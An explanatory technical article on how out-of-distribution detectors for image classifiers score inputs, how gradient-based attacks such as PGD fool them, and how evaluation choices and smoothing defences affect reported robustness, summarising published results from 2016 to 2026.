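# Adversarial attacks on out-of-distribution detectors and input smoothing as a defence

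## How an out-of-distribution detector works and what it means to attack one

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine learning model's training data. Inputs of the same kind as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Most models return an answer for any input in the right format, even when no sensible answer exists. A detector adds a second output, the OOD score, which is a number that measures how closely the input resembles the training data. Engineers can use this score to have the system reject unfamiliar inputs or pass them to a person.

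Many detectors do well on ordinary data, but they compute their scores with neural networks, whose output can change a lot when the input changes very little. An attacker can therefore make small changes to an image that raise the score until an out-of-distribution image passes as in-distribution, or lower it until an in-distribution image looks out-of-distribution. Some defences retrain the network on altered images. Others leave the network unchanged and smooth its output by adding random noise to several copies of the input, scoring each copy, and taking a summary such as the median.

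### Why a classifier needs a detector

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A classifier that has learned from its 50,000 training images always returns one of those ten classes, even for a photograph of a house number from SVHN, a collection of digits from street scenes. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows an example in which a CIFAR-10 classifier gave its chosen class a probability of 0.99 for an SVHN digit and 1.0 for a genuine CIFAR-10 image. Nobody would guess from those two probabilities alone that one of the images belonged to none of the ten classes.

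The probabilities come from a function called the softmax. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_i e^{f_i}}$$

The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a near-certain probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that some training runs of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier still label SVHN digits with high confidence, while other runs of the same recipe do much better.

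Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that a classifier's confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, though still too high to take at face value. This difference makes detection possible, because confidence can be useful for ranking inputs even when it is misleading as a probability.

### The scores

Most of the detectors that matter for smoothing are post-hoc, meaning that engineers can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. They differ in which part of the network's computation they use. (A few, such as ODIN and PRO, also nudge the input before scoring it.)

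Papers differ on whether a high score means an input is OOD or ID. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that puts about forty detection methods through the same tests, defines a score that is high for OOD inputs. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), which introduces the smoothing detector ROSS, uses a score that is high for ID inputs. Flipping the sign converts one into the other. All the formulas below use the second convention, so a high score means the input looks in-distribution.

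**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, and it is simply the probability of the predicted class, $\max_k p_k$.

**Energy** skips the step of turning logits into probabilities. The score is the negative of a quantity that Liu, Owens and colleagues borrow from physics, the free energy. With their temperature parameter at its usual value of 1, it comes to

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_i e^{f_i}$$

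Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy score but not MSP. Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs the logits 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 152.1. MSP is 148.4 / 152.1 = 0.976, and the energy score is the natural logarithm of 152.1, or 5.02. Adding 5 to every logit gives 10, 6 and 5. All three exponentials grow by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change and MSP is still 0.976, but the energy score rises to 10.02.

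MSP therefore discards the overall level of the logits, which is informative because familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits. The energy scores, 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the genuine CIFAR-10 image, are much easier to tell apart than the MSP scores of 0.99 and 1.0.

**Generalised entropy (GEN)** goes back to the probabilities but uses more of them than the largest. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, define it as

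$$S_{\text{GEN}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,(1-p_{(m)})^{\gamma}$$

where $p_{(1)}, p_{(2)}, \dots$ are the probabilities in descending order and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The score is zero when one class has all the probability and falls as the probability spreads out. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value they recommend, the three logits above give −1.96, while three equal probabilities give −2.58. A small $\gamma$ makes the score react sharply to slight departures from certainty. The cost is that, with a thousand classes, random variation among hundreds of tiny probabilities can swamp the sum, so they keep only the top 100. GEN inherits one limitation from MSP: adding a constant to every logit leaves it unchanged.

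The remaining scores use features, the long list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input's features $z$ lie from the nearest class of training data. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, sets out the procedure. Compute the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how features scatter around those averages. Then

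$$\text{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k), \qquad S_{\text{MD}} = -\min_k \text{MD}_k(z)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences along directions in which the training features vary less. This is meant to place the house number far from all ten class averages, even if its top logit is large.

**Relative Mahalanobis distance** is a correction that Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed for foreign inputs that look much like the training data. It fits one more Gaussian distribution to all the training features together, ignoring their labels, and subtracts the distance to that:

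$$S_{\text{RMD}} = -\min_k \left[\text{MD}_k(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)\right]$$

Part of any input's distance reflects variation that all the classes share, and this part helps little in deciding whether the input belongs to one of them. The subtraction is meant to remove that part.

**fDBD**, short for fast decision boundary based detector, starts from a different intuition: a classifier should be harder to talk out of its answer on familiar inputs. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measure how far the features would have to move before the prediction changed to some other class $c$. The exact distance is expensive to compute, because class $c$ must overtake every rival to become the prediction. They settle for the distance at which $c$ overtakes the current prediction $\hat{y}$, which can never be larger than the exact one:

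$$\tilde{D}(z,c) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat{y}}-w_c)^T z + (b_{\hat{y}}-b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat{y}}-w_c\rVert_2}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets of the last layer, so the numerator is the gap between two logits. The fDBD score averages this distance over all the other classes and divides by $\lVert z-\mu_{\text{train}}\rVert_2$, the distance between the features and the overall training average. Liu and Qin added the division because distances to the boundary grow for both ID and OOD inputs as features move away from the average. Without it, an OOD input with extreme features could be mistaken for an ID input with ordinary ones. Their classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without the fDBD calculation.

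### Thresholds, near-OOD and far-OOD

A detector accepts an input as ID if $S(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, and flags it as OOD otherwise. For example, with the energy score and a threshold of 8, the detector flags the house number, which scores 7.11, and accepts the CIFAR-10 image, which scores 11.19.

Some out-of-distribution (OOD) images are harder to detect than others. OpenOOD sorts its OOD test images into two groups. Near-OOD images look similar to the training data but belong to other classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show everyday objects such as bottles and apples. Far-OOD images are clearly different from the training data. For CIFAR-10, they are digits (MNIST and SVHN), textures and scenery, so the house number is a far-OOD input. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that similarity of content is hard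 to judge, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how difficult they were for detectors in practice.

An image's content determines whether it is OOD in this benchmark, regardless of image quality. A blurred photograph of a truck is still in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier because "truck" is still the correct label.

### AUROC, FPR95 and the question of which class is positive

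The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores above a randomly chosen OOD input. Suppose three ID images score 11, 9 and 6, and two OOD images score 7 and 4. The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 6 against 7), so AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. A value below 50% means the detector ranks OOD inputs above ID inputs more often than not, which rarely happens by accident but is quite common under attack.

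AUROC needs no threshold, and it is the same whether the ID or the OOD class is called "positive". Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the labels and flipping the sign of the score leaves every comparison unchanged.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It is the share of the other class that the detector gets wrong when the threshold is set so that it recognises 95% of the positive class. What FPR95 measures therefore depends on which class is treated as positive.

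- Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive in OpenOOD. FPR95 is then the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the foreign ones, i.e. a false alarm rate.
- Liu, Owens and colleagues treat ID as positive in the energy paper. FPR95 is then the share of foreign inputs that slip through when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

FPR95 can differ widely for the same detector depending on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. For example, if ten of 100 OOD images score above all 100 ID images and the other ninety score below them all, AUROC is 90%. With ID as positive, the threshold sits near the bottom of the ID scores, so the detector accepts the ten high-scoring OOD images and FPR95 is 10%. With OOD as positive, the detector has to catch 95 OOD images, including five of those ten. The threshold must then be above every ID score, so the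 detector flags every ID image as OOD and FPR95 is 100%.

Stoica and colleagues follow the OpenOOD protocol but do not name the positive class in their main text. Their results suggest that it is OOD. ROSS takes a median-smoothed score and adds a bonus only if the score is above a cut-off, which is set so that about 95% of ID images exceed it. The bonus never moves a score across the cut-off. If ID were the positive class, the FPR95 threshold would fall almost exactly at the cut-off, and ROSS and the plain median would have nearly identical FPR95. The reported values are 45.77% for ROSS and 53.79% for the plain median. Treating OOD as the positive class is an inference, but it is hard to see what else would explain the gap, so the FPR95 figures for ROSS are best read as false alarm rates.

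Setting a threshold that catches 95% of foreign inputs requires a sample of those inputs, which the operator of a deployed system usually lacks. Liu, Owens and colleagues describe the more common practice of setting the threshold using familiar data alone.

On unaltered images, the OpenOOD results give a sense of where the base scores stand. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
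|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 77.0 | 86.4 |

The simple baseline, MSP, performs surprisingly well. Energy beats it in some columns and loses in others. The house number example makes energy look better than it is, because over the whole SVHN dataset Liu, Owens and colleagues measured a slightly higher AUROC for MSP (91.89%) than for energy (90.96%). Plain Mahalanobis distance is not much better than guessing on near-OOD images for ImageNet, but the relative version recovers most of the loss.

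This comparison omits GEN and fDBD, but their papers report gains over MSP. Liu, Lochman and Zach measured an average AUROC of 85.75% for GEN across four ImageNet classifiers, against 81.19% for MSP. Liu and Qin measured 94.20% for fDBD on CIFAR-10, against 90.14% for MSP. The papers use different test sets, so their figures are not comparable with the table or with each other.

### What it means to attack a detector

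An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a pattern of small changes to the pixels, in order to move the score. Stoica and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem with a constraint. For an OOD input, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} S(x+\delta)$$

and for an ID input, for the minimum of the same expression. The first is a score-raising attack, or PGD-max, and the second a score-lowering attack, or PGD-min. In the running example, a score-raising attack on the house number has to lift its energy from 7.11 to at least 8. If it succeeds, the system accepts a digit as one of its ten familiar classes. A score-lowering attack on a photograph of a truck causes a false alarm, which sounds less serious, although enough of them would bury whoever reviews the flagged inputs.

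With no limit on $\delta$, the attacker could replace the house number with a picture of a truck, and the detector would be right to accept it. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ therefore keeps the change small enough that the content stays the same. Most papers measure the size of the change by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Some use the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

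A common budget is 8/255. Digital images store the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value move up or down by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the attacker may change all of them at once. If every value moves by the full 8 steps, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is about 1.74 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that changes of this size do not alter what an image shows, and criticise earlier work for testing with budgets as small as 1/255.

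The standard way to search for a good perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, which shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel value to raise the score. They move every value a small step in that direction (or the opposite one, to lower the score), bring any value outside the budget back within it, and repeat. Azizmalayeri and colleagues start from a random point within the budget and use a step size of $2.5\,\epsilon/N$ for $N$ steps. With a budget $\epsilon$ of 8/255 and ten steps, each step changes a pixel value by 2/255. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step version of PGD.

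PGD needs gradients, so the attacker must have the network's weights, which makes this a white-box attack. All the scores above are computed from logits or features, so their gradients are easy to obtain. A black-box attacker, who lacks the weights, might instead craft the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target.

Attacks also differ in what they optimise. An attack on the classifier tries to change the predicted label and may barely change the detector's OOD score. An end-to-end attack targets that score directly. An adaptive attack also accounts for any defence in place, for example by optimising through the noise that a smoothing defence adds.

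### Which inputs the attacker changes, and the worst case

Depending on the paper, the attacker can alter only the ID test images, only the OOD test images, or both. We now assume that the attacker can shift any of the five earlier scores by 3.

| Images under attack | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11, 9, 6 | 7, 4 | 83% |
| ID only | 8, 6, 3 | 7, 4 | 50% |
| OOD only | 11, 9, 6 | 10, 7 | 50% |
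| Both | 8, 6, 3 | 10, 7 | 17% |

Attacking both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is much harsher than attacking only one, because the two sets of scores move towards and then past each other. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe this as effectively doubling the attack budget, and they report each setting separately. Stoica and colleagues report PGD-min and PGD-max in separate columns, so their figures are comparable with one-sided results from other papers, not with two-sided ones.

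FPR95 needs careful interpretation when OOD is the positive class and the OOD images are attacked. The attack raises their scores, so the threshold that catches 95% of them also rises, and the detector raises more false alarms on untouched ID images. In a deployed system with a fixed threshold, the same attack would instead let more OOD inputs through.

The quantity one would ideally like to have is the worst-case AUROC: the AUROC when every perturbation is the most damaging one that the budget allows. For a random ID input $x$ and a random OOD input $u$, with both under attack, it is

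$$P\left(\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\epsilon} S(x+\delta) \;>\; \max_{\lVert\delta'\rVert\leq\epsilon} S(u+\delta')\right)$$

In a one-sided attack, the score on the other side does not change. Researchers usually can't compute this number for a large network because finding the true minimum or maximum is too hard, so they approach it from two directions.

The AUROC measured under an attack such as PGD is at least as high as the worst-case AUROC, because the attack finds real perturbations but may miss more damaging ones. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can push a score past some bound. Computing the AUROC from these bounds instead of the scores gives a guaranteed lower bound on the worst-case AUROC.

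In the toy example, when only OOD images are attacked and their scores can shift by at most 3, the worst-case AUROC is 50%. A weak attack that shifts the scores by only 1.5 produces OOD scores of 8.5 and 5.5. The AUROC stays at 83%, so the detector looks perfectly robust. A certificate that rules out shifts above 4.5 gives bounds of 11.5 and 8.5 and guarantees an AUROC of at least 33%. The true worst case lies between these two AUROCs, and a wide gap may mean that the attack was weak, the proof was loose, or both. Because a weak attack can make a detector look robust, Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran PGD for a hundred steps against their own detector. They used only ten against the existing detectors because ten were enough to break most of them.

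## Attacks on the detector's own score, 2019 to 2024

To get the house number past the detector, an attacker has to raise its energy from 7.11 to 8, a gain of 0.89. Each pixel needs to contribute very little to this. For a small perturbation, the change in the score is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the change in each value times the gradient of the score at that value. The attacker gains most by moving every value by the full budget in the direction of its own gradient:

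$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) \approx \epsilon \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, gradients with an average size of 0.0092 are enough to add 0.89 to the energy. At that average, taking one value from black to full brightness would change the energy by less than 0.01, but the attack shifts every value in the direction that raises the energy, so about three thousand small effects add up.

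Random noise doesn't do this, because some of its changes raise the score and others lower it. If all the gradients have the same size, noise that moves every value up or down by 8/255 at random typically shifts the energy by about 0.016, 1/55 as much as the attack does. A detector can therefore be stable under noise and still fail badly against an attacker who has its gradients.

### Why ordinary training doesn't prevent this

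A classifier learns only to assign high probability to the right label on ID images. Its training objective has no term for the energy score of an OOD image, such as a photo of a house number, or for how fast that score changes with the pixels. The detectors also compute their scores from the same logits and features that make classifiers vulnerable to small perturbations, so they are vulnerable too.

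For one large family of networks there is a more basic problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks whose units apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. They proved that for almost any input $x$, multiplying all its values by a large enough factor $\alpha$ brings the classifier's confidence as close to 100% as one likes:

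$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\; \max_k\, p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions, and each region is convex. A straight line from the origin through $x$ can't leave a convex region and come back to it later, so from some point onwards it stays in one region for good. There, the logit of class $k$ is

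$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, one logit pulls away from the others as $\alpha$ grows, and the softmax turns the widening gap into near-certainty. Suppose there are two classes with equal constants, and their slopes differ by 0.5. The confidence is 62% at $\alpha = 1$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$. The theorem needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in the same region.

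Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax (temperature scaling) only makes the effect appear farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues concluded that no adjustment of the softmax output can solve the problem for ReLU networks. They also showed that radial basis function networks do not have this problem. The outputs of these networks fade with distance from the training points, so the networks give every class nearly equal probability far from the data.

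The theorem does not strictly apply to attacks that use valid images, because pixel values can't grow without bound. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

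The theorem also has little bearing on Mahalanobis distance. In the last region the features also move along a straight line, so their distance from the class averages normally grows and the input looks more and more OOD. If overconfidence far from the data were the only problem, a Mahalanobis detector would be fairly safe.

A further experiment by Hein and colleagues comes closer to the attacks that followed. They started from noise images and ran PGD for 200 steps to maximise the classifier's confidence, i.e. the MSP score. The budget was 0.3 per pixel value, almost ten times 8/255, but the results still looked like noise. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 82.7% for the original noise to 3.5% for the altered noise. They then trained a network to be undecided on noise images. Its average confidence on fresh noise dropped to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and AUROC rose to 100%.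 The same attack brought the confidence back to 98.5% and AUROC down to 3.2%. Training had lowered the score at the noise images without controlling it in their neighbourhood. (MNIST was an exception, where this training also withstood the attack.)

### Strong detectors and a very small budget

In 2022, Fort tested whether larger networks, which separate familiar and unfamiliar images far better, are also harder to fool. The test used a near-OOD task that had been difficult for years, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The base model was ViT-L/16, a large Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It was pre-trained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With Mahalanobis distance as the score, it reached an AUROC of 97.98%, above a human benchmark of about 96%.

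The attack repeated the fast gradient sign step up to 30 times on 128 CIFAR-10 images and left the CIFAR-100 images unchanged. Fort then measured the scores at a perturbation of 1/255, a single brightness step per value. The test also included CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and text into a shared feature space. CLIP needs no training on the task ("zero-shot"). Its score was the image's best match among the CIFAR-100 class names minus its best match among the CIFAR-10 names.

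| Score | AUROC, unaltered (%) | AUROC, OOD images attacked at 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CLIP zero-shot | 94.68 | below 10 |

Three of the four detectors did worse than guessing, so they usually scored an attacked CIFAR-10 image as more typical of CIFAR-100 than a genuine CIFAR-100 image. In one example, the attack reduced the Mahalanobis distance of an airplane photograph from about 2,800, a typical value for the OOD images, to about 600, low enough to mark it clearly as in-distribution.

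Relative Mahalanobis distance resisted the attack much better than the plain version, possibly because a perturbation that moves the features changes both distances in the formula, and the subtraction cancels part of the change. The advantage was much smaller on an easier task. With SVHN digits as the OOD data, plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 99.40% to 34.47% and the relative version from 97.19% to 43.22%. The detectors separate these far-OOD images almost perfectly without an attack, but that did not protect them against one.

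Fort also averaged the scores of two networks, a ViT-L/16 and a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer. Both took smaller images than in the main test. Under attack, the two networks separately had AUROCs of 56.14% and 54.94% with Mahalanobis distance, and the average of their scores reached 68.67%. With relative Mahalanobis distance the figures were 69.82% and 68.53% separately and 78.64% together. The attack targeted the averaged score, so the attacker already knew about the ensemble. A single perturbation now had to work on two networks at once, which is harder but evidently not hard enough. (Fort prints the last loss as 9.05 points, but the AUROCs before and after the attack, 97.69% and 78.64%, differ by 19.05.)

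The most important qualification is that the attack in the main test altered enlarged images. CIFAR images measure 32 × 32 pixels, but the transformer takes images of 384 × 384, which have 144 times as many values. When Fort restricted the changes to the original small image, AUROC fell only from 97.98% to 93.11% with Mahalanobis distance, and from 97.11% to 90.13% with the relative version. That test used just 32 images, but the difference is large. Changing one pixel in the small image shifts a whole block of the enlarged one, so the attacker cannot push neighbouring pixels within that block in opposite directions.

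The more relevant figure depends on the system. If the system receives small files and enlarges them itself, the attacker can alter only the small version, and the collapse in the table overstates the danger at 1/255. Ordinary photographs already have many pixels, so the larger losses are probably the better guide for them.

### The same question at the usual budget

Researchers normally allow a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, eight times as large as 1/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used this budget to attack the detection score itself, and averaged the results over eight OOD datasets: MNIST, Tiny ImageNet, Places365, LSUN, iSUN, Birds, Flowers and COIL-100. Some of these are easy to tell apart from CIFAR-10, which helps the detectors. The table shows AUROC in per cent for undefended detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

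| Detector | Unaltered | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, MSP | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT, relative Mahalanobis | 95.1 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 2.5 |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 |

The Vision Transformer with Mahalanobis distance was the best detector on unaltered images and the worst when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked. It scored 0.0% under that attack, which means it still separated the two groups perfectly, but in the wrong order.

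Relative Mahalanobis distance no longer helped much. It did slightly worse than the plain version when only the OOD images changed, and it reached just 2.5% in the two-sided test. The advantage Fort found at 1/255 seems to disappear with a larger perturbation budget.

MSP was easier to raise than to lower, while the Mahalanobis score was easier to lower. An attacker can raise MSP by pushing up any one logit, but lowering it means balancing several classes against each other. The Mahalanobis score drops whenever the features move away from the class averages, which they can do in many directions, but raising it means steering them towards one particular average. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, but it suggests that a defence tested in one direction could be weak in the other.

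OpenGAN is a separate network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. Its 26.6% was the best two-sided result in the table, but its scores depend partly on the other images in the same batch, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues regard as an information leak. A version that works directly on pixels fell from 81.8% to 0.0%. The problem therefore isn't limited to scores added to a finished classifier.

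Earlier defences did better than undefended detectors but still worse than random guessing. The strongest, which used an adversarially trained classifier, reached 41.5% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on CIFAR-100 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked. The team's own defence, ATD, reached 69.3% and 55.3%.

### Why earlier tests looked better

Several of those defences had published evidence of robustness, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to the target of the earlier attacks. OSAD, a 2020 defence that adds denoising layers to adversarial training, was tested by attacking the classifier and then checking whether the detector still worked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked both the classifier and the detector's score, for OSAD and for ATD, and measured the results of each attack.

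| Defence and target of the attack | Classification accuracy (%) | Detection AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OSAD, classifier attacked | 41.9 | 81.3 |
| OSAD, detector attacked | 77.7 | 54.4 |
| ATD, classifier attacked | 62.2 | 91.8 |
| ATD, detector attacked | 84.7 | 83.7 |

Each attack mainly damaged what it targeted. OSAD was a decent detector under the attack on the classifier, at 81.3%. The attack on its detection score brought it close to chance when only the in-distribution images were attacked, and down to 25.1% when the out-of-distribution images were attacked as well.

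An attack can fool the classifier without fooling the detector. Suppose a photograph of a truck has the logits from the earlier example, now 5 for truck, 1 for ship and 0 for bird, which give an MSP of 0.976. An attack on the classifier might change the logits to 1, 9 and 0, so that the system labels the truck a ship. MSP rises to 0.9995, and the detector correctly accepts the photograph as familiar. An attack meant to lower the score would instead have to bring the logits closer together. A researcher who ran only the first attack would conclude that the detector had performed well under attack, even though the attack didn't target it.

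Small attack budgets also made detectors look robust. The original tests of ALOE, another retraining defence, allowed changes of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10. AUROC can drop steeply beyond that point. Stoica and colleagues measured an AUROC of 57.81% for undefended MSP on CIFAR-10 under a score-raising attack at 2/255, and 3.76% at 8/255. Fort's results show that 1/255 can be enough to break a detector, so a test at that budget is useful for exposing weak detectors, but passing it is weak evidence of robustness to larger changes that are still hard to see.

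Other tests altered only the ID images or only the OOD images. ATOM, a defence designed only against attacks on OOD images, had an AUROC of 98.3% on unaltered data. Under a 100-step attack at 8/255, its AUROC fell to 44.7% when the attack altered the OOD images and to 15.6% when it altered the ID images. A real attacker may care about only one direction, since someone who wants to get an unfamiliar input past the system has no reason to cause false alarms. A defence meant only for that attacker should claim robustness only in that direction.

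### Evading the classifier and evading the detector

Part of the confusion is that "adversarially robust OOD detection" has two meanings. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) distinguished the two and studied the one that this section has so far treated as a mistake. They deliberately attacked the classifier and tested whether a post-hoc detector would flag the altered images. In this sense, the detector's task is to catch ID images that someone has tampered with, such as the image of a truck that the classifier now labels a ship.

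The tests covered 16 post-hoc detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark and four attacks. The attacks that have a budget used 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. PGD changed the label of more than 99% of the images. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary, changed the label of every image. In the table below, AUROC is the chance that an unaltered image scores above an attacked one, so a high value means the detector detects the attack.

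| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.62 | 86.85 | 4.08 | 60.76 |
| Energy | 39.61 | 84.71 | 0.12 | 63.79 |
| GEN | 41.75 | 85.98 | 0.21 | 62.96 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.48 | 79.60 | 99.95 | 49.18 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.70 | 85.75 | 95.23 | 65.11 |

(The ImageNet figures are for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.)

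The scores that use logits or probabilities behave as the truck example suggests. PGD keeps changing the image after the label has changed, so the wrong class ends up with a very high logit. On ImageNet, attacked images had higher energy scores than genuine ones in nearly every comparison. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where the classifier gives two classes similar probabilities, and the same scores detect its images fairly often on CIFAR-10.

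Mahalanobis distance showed the opposite pattern, detecting PGD on ImageNet almost perfectly but doing no better than guessing against DeepFool. This is plausibly because PGD moves the features far from every class average, while DeepFool hardly moves them. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the method's partial success to its use of the covariance between features.

The PGD attack in that test did not target the Mahalanobis distance, so the 99.95% does not show that the distance is robust in general. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the distance directly, in a different network, AUROC fell to 0.0%.

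The two goals also conflict. Azizmalayeri and colleagues want a perturbed truck to keep its high score because it is still a truck, whereas Lorenz and colleagues want the detector to flag it because the classifier will get it wrong. A detector that rejected every perturbed image would meet the second goal but fail the first on ID images. Rejecting a truck that the classifier would mislabel may well be right for the system's operator, but if the attack changed only the score and the label is still correct, rejecting the image is a false alarm. Anyone reporting a robustness figure for an OOD detector therefore needs to state which inputs the attacker changed and what the right response would have been.

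Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing for detectors. The first uses strong attacks rather than the one-step gradient method, and the second uses larger datasets and models than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The third adds a deliberate countermeasure, and the fourth tests against adaptive attacks, including ones that make OOD images appear to be ID. Their own experiments cover the first two levels, and attacks on the detector's score belong to the fourth. They urge all developers to do at least the first, and say that withstanding adaptive attacks need not be the ultimate goal of an OOD detector. That may be reasonable for a detector that only has to handle natural changes in the data, but it isn't enough for one that has to stop an adversary.

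### Detectors that use vision-language models

Many detectors built since Fort's test use CLIP or similar models. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which the system compares an image with text prompts for the known classes and often with prompts for things outside them. A weak match to the known classes or a strong match to the other prompts lowers the score. A popular version, maximum concept matching (MCM), uses only the names of the known classes and applies a softmax to the similarities, much as MSP does to logits.

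Few organisations can train foundational vision models, and many users download the same handful and run them unchanged. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, point out that an attacker can often guess which model a system uses and compute gradients on an identical copy. An outsider can then carry out an attack that normally requires inside access.

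The score-lowering attack by Inkawhich and colleagues requires no knowledge of the classes. It alters an image so that its features point as far away as possible from those of the original. They tested it on photographs of cat and dog breeds with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, and set the MCM threshold to accept 95% of the unaltered photographs. The largest CLIP transformer they attacked then flagged 98.7% of the altered photographs as OOD. Other CLIP models, which had not been used to create the attack, flagged 89.8% of the same images on average. Inkawhich and colleagues report that the attack was still devastating at 8/255, while random noise at 16/255 had very little effect.

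The perturbations also carried over to models with quite different training. A detector that combined DINOv2, which learns from images without any text, with a simple classifier on top of its features flagged 79.2% of the images crafted on two CLIP models. For SWAG, another large image model, the figure was 91.5%. Success depended on the task. With a hundred ImageNet classes instead of pets, other CLIP models flagged on average only 54.5% of the images crafted on the largest transformer.

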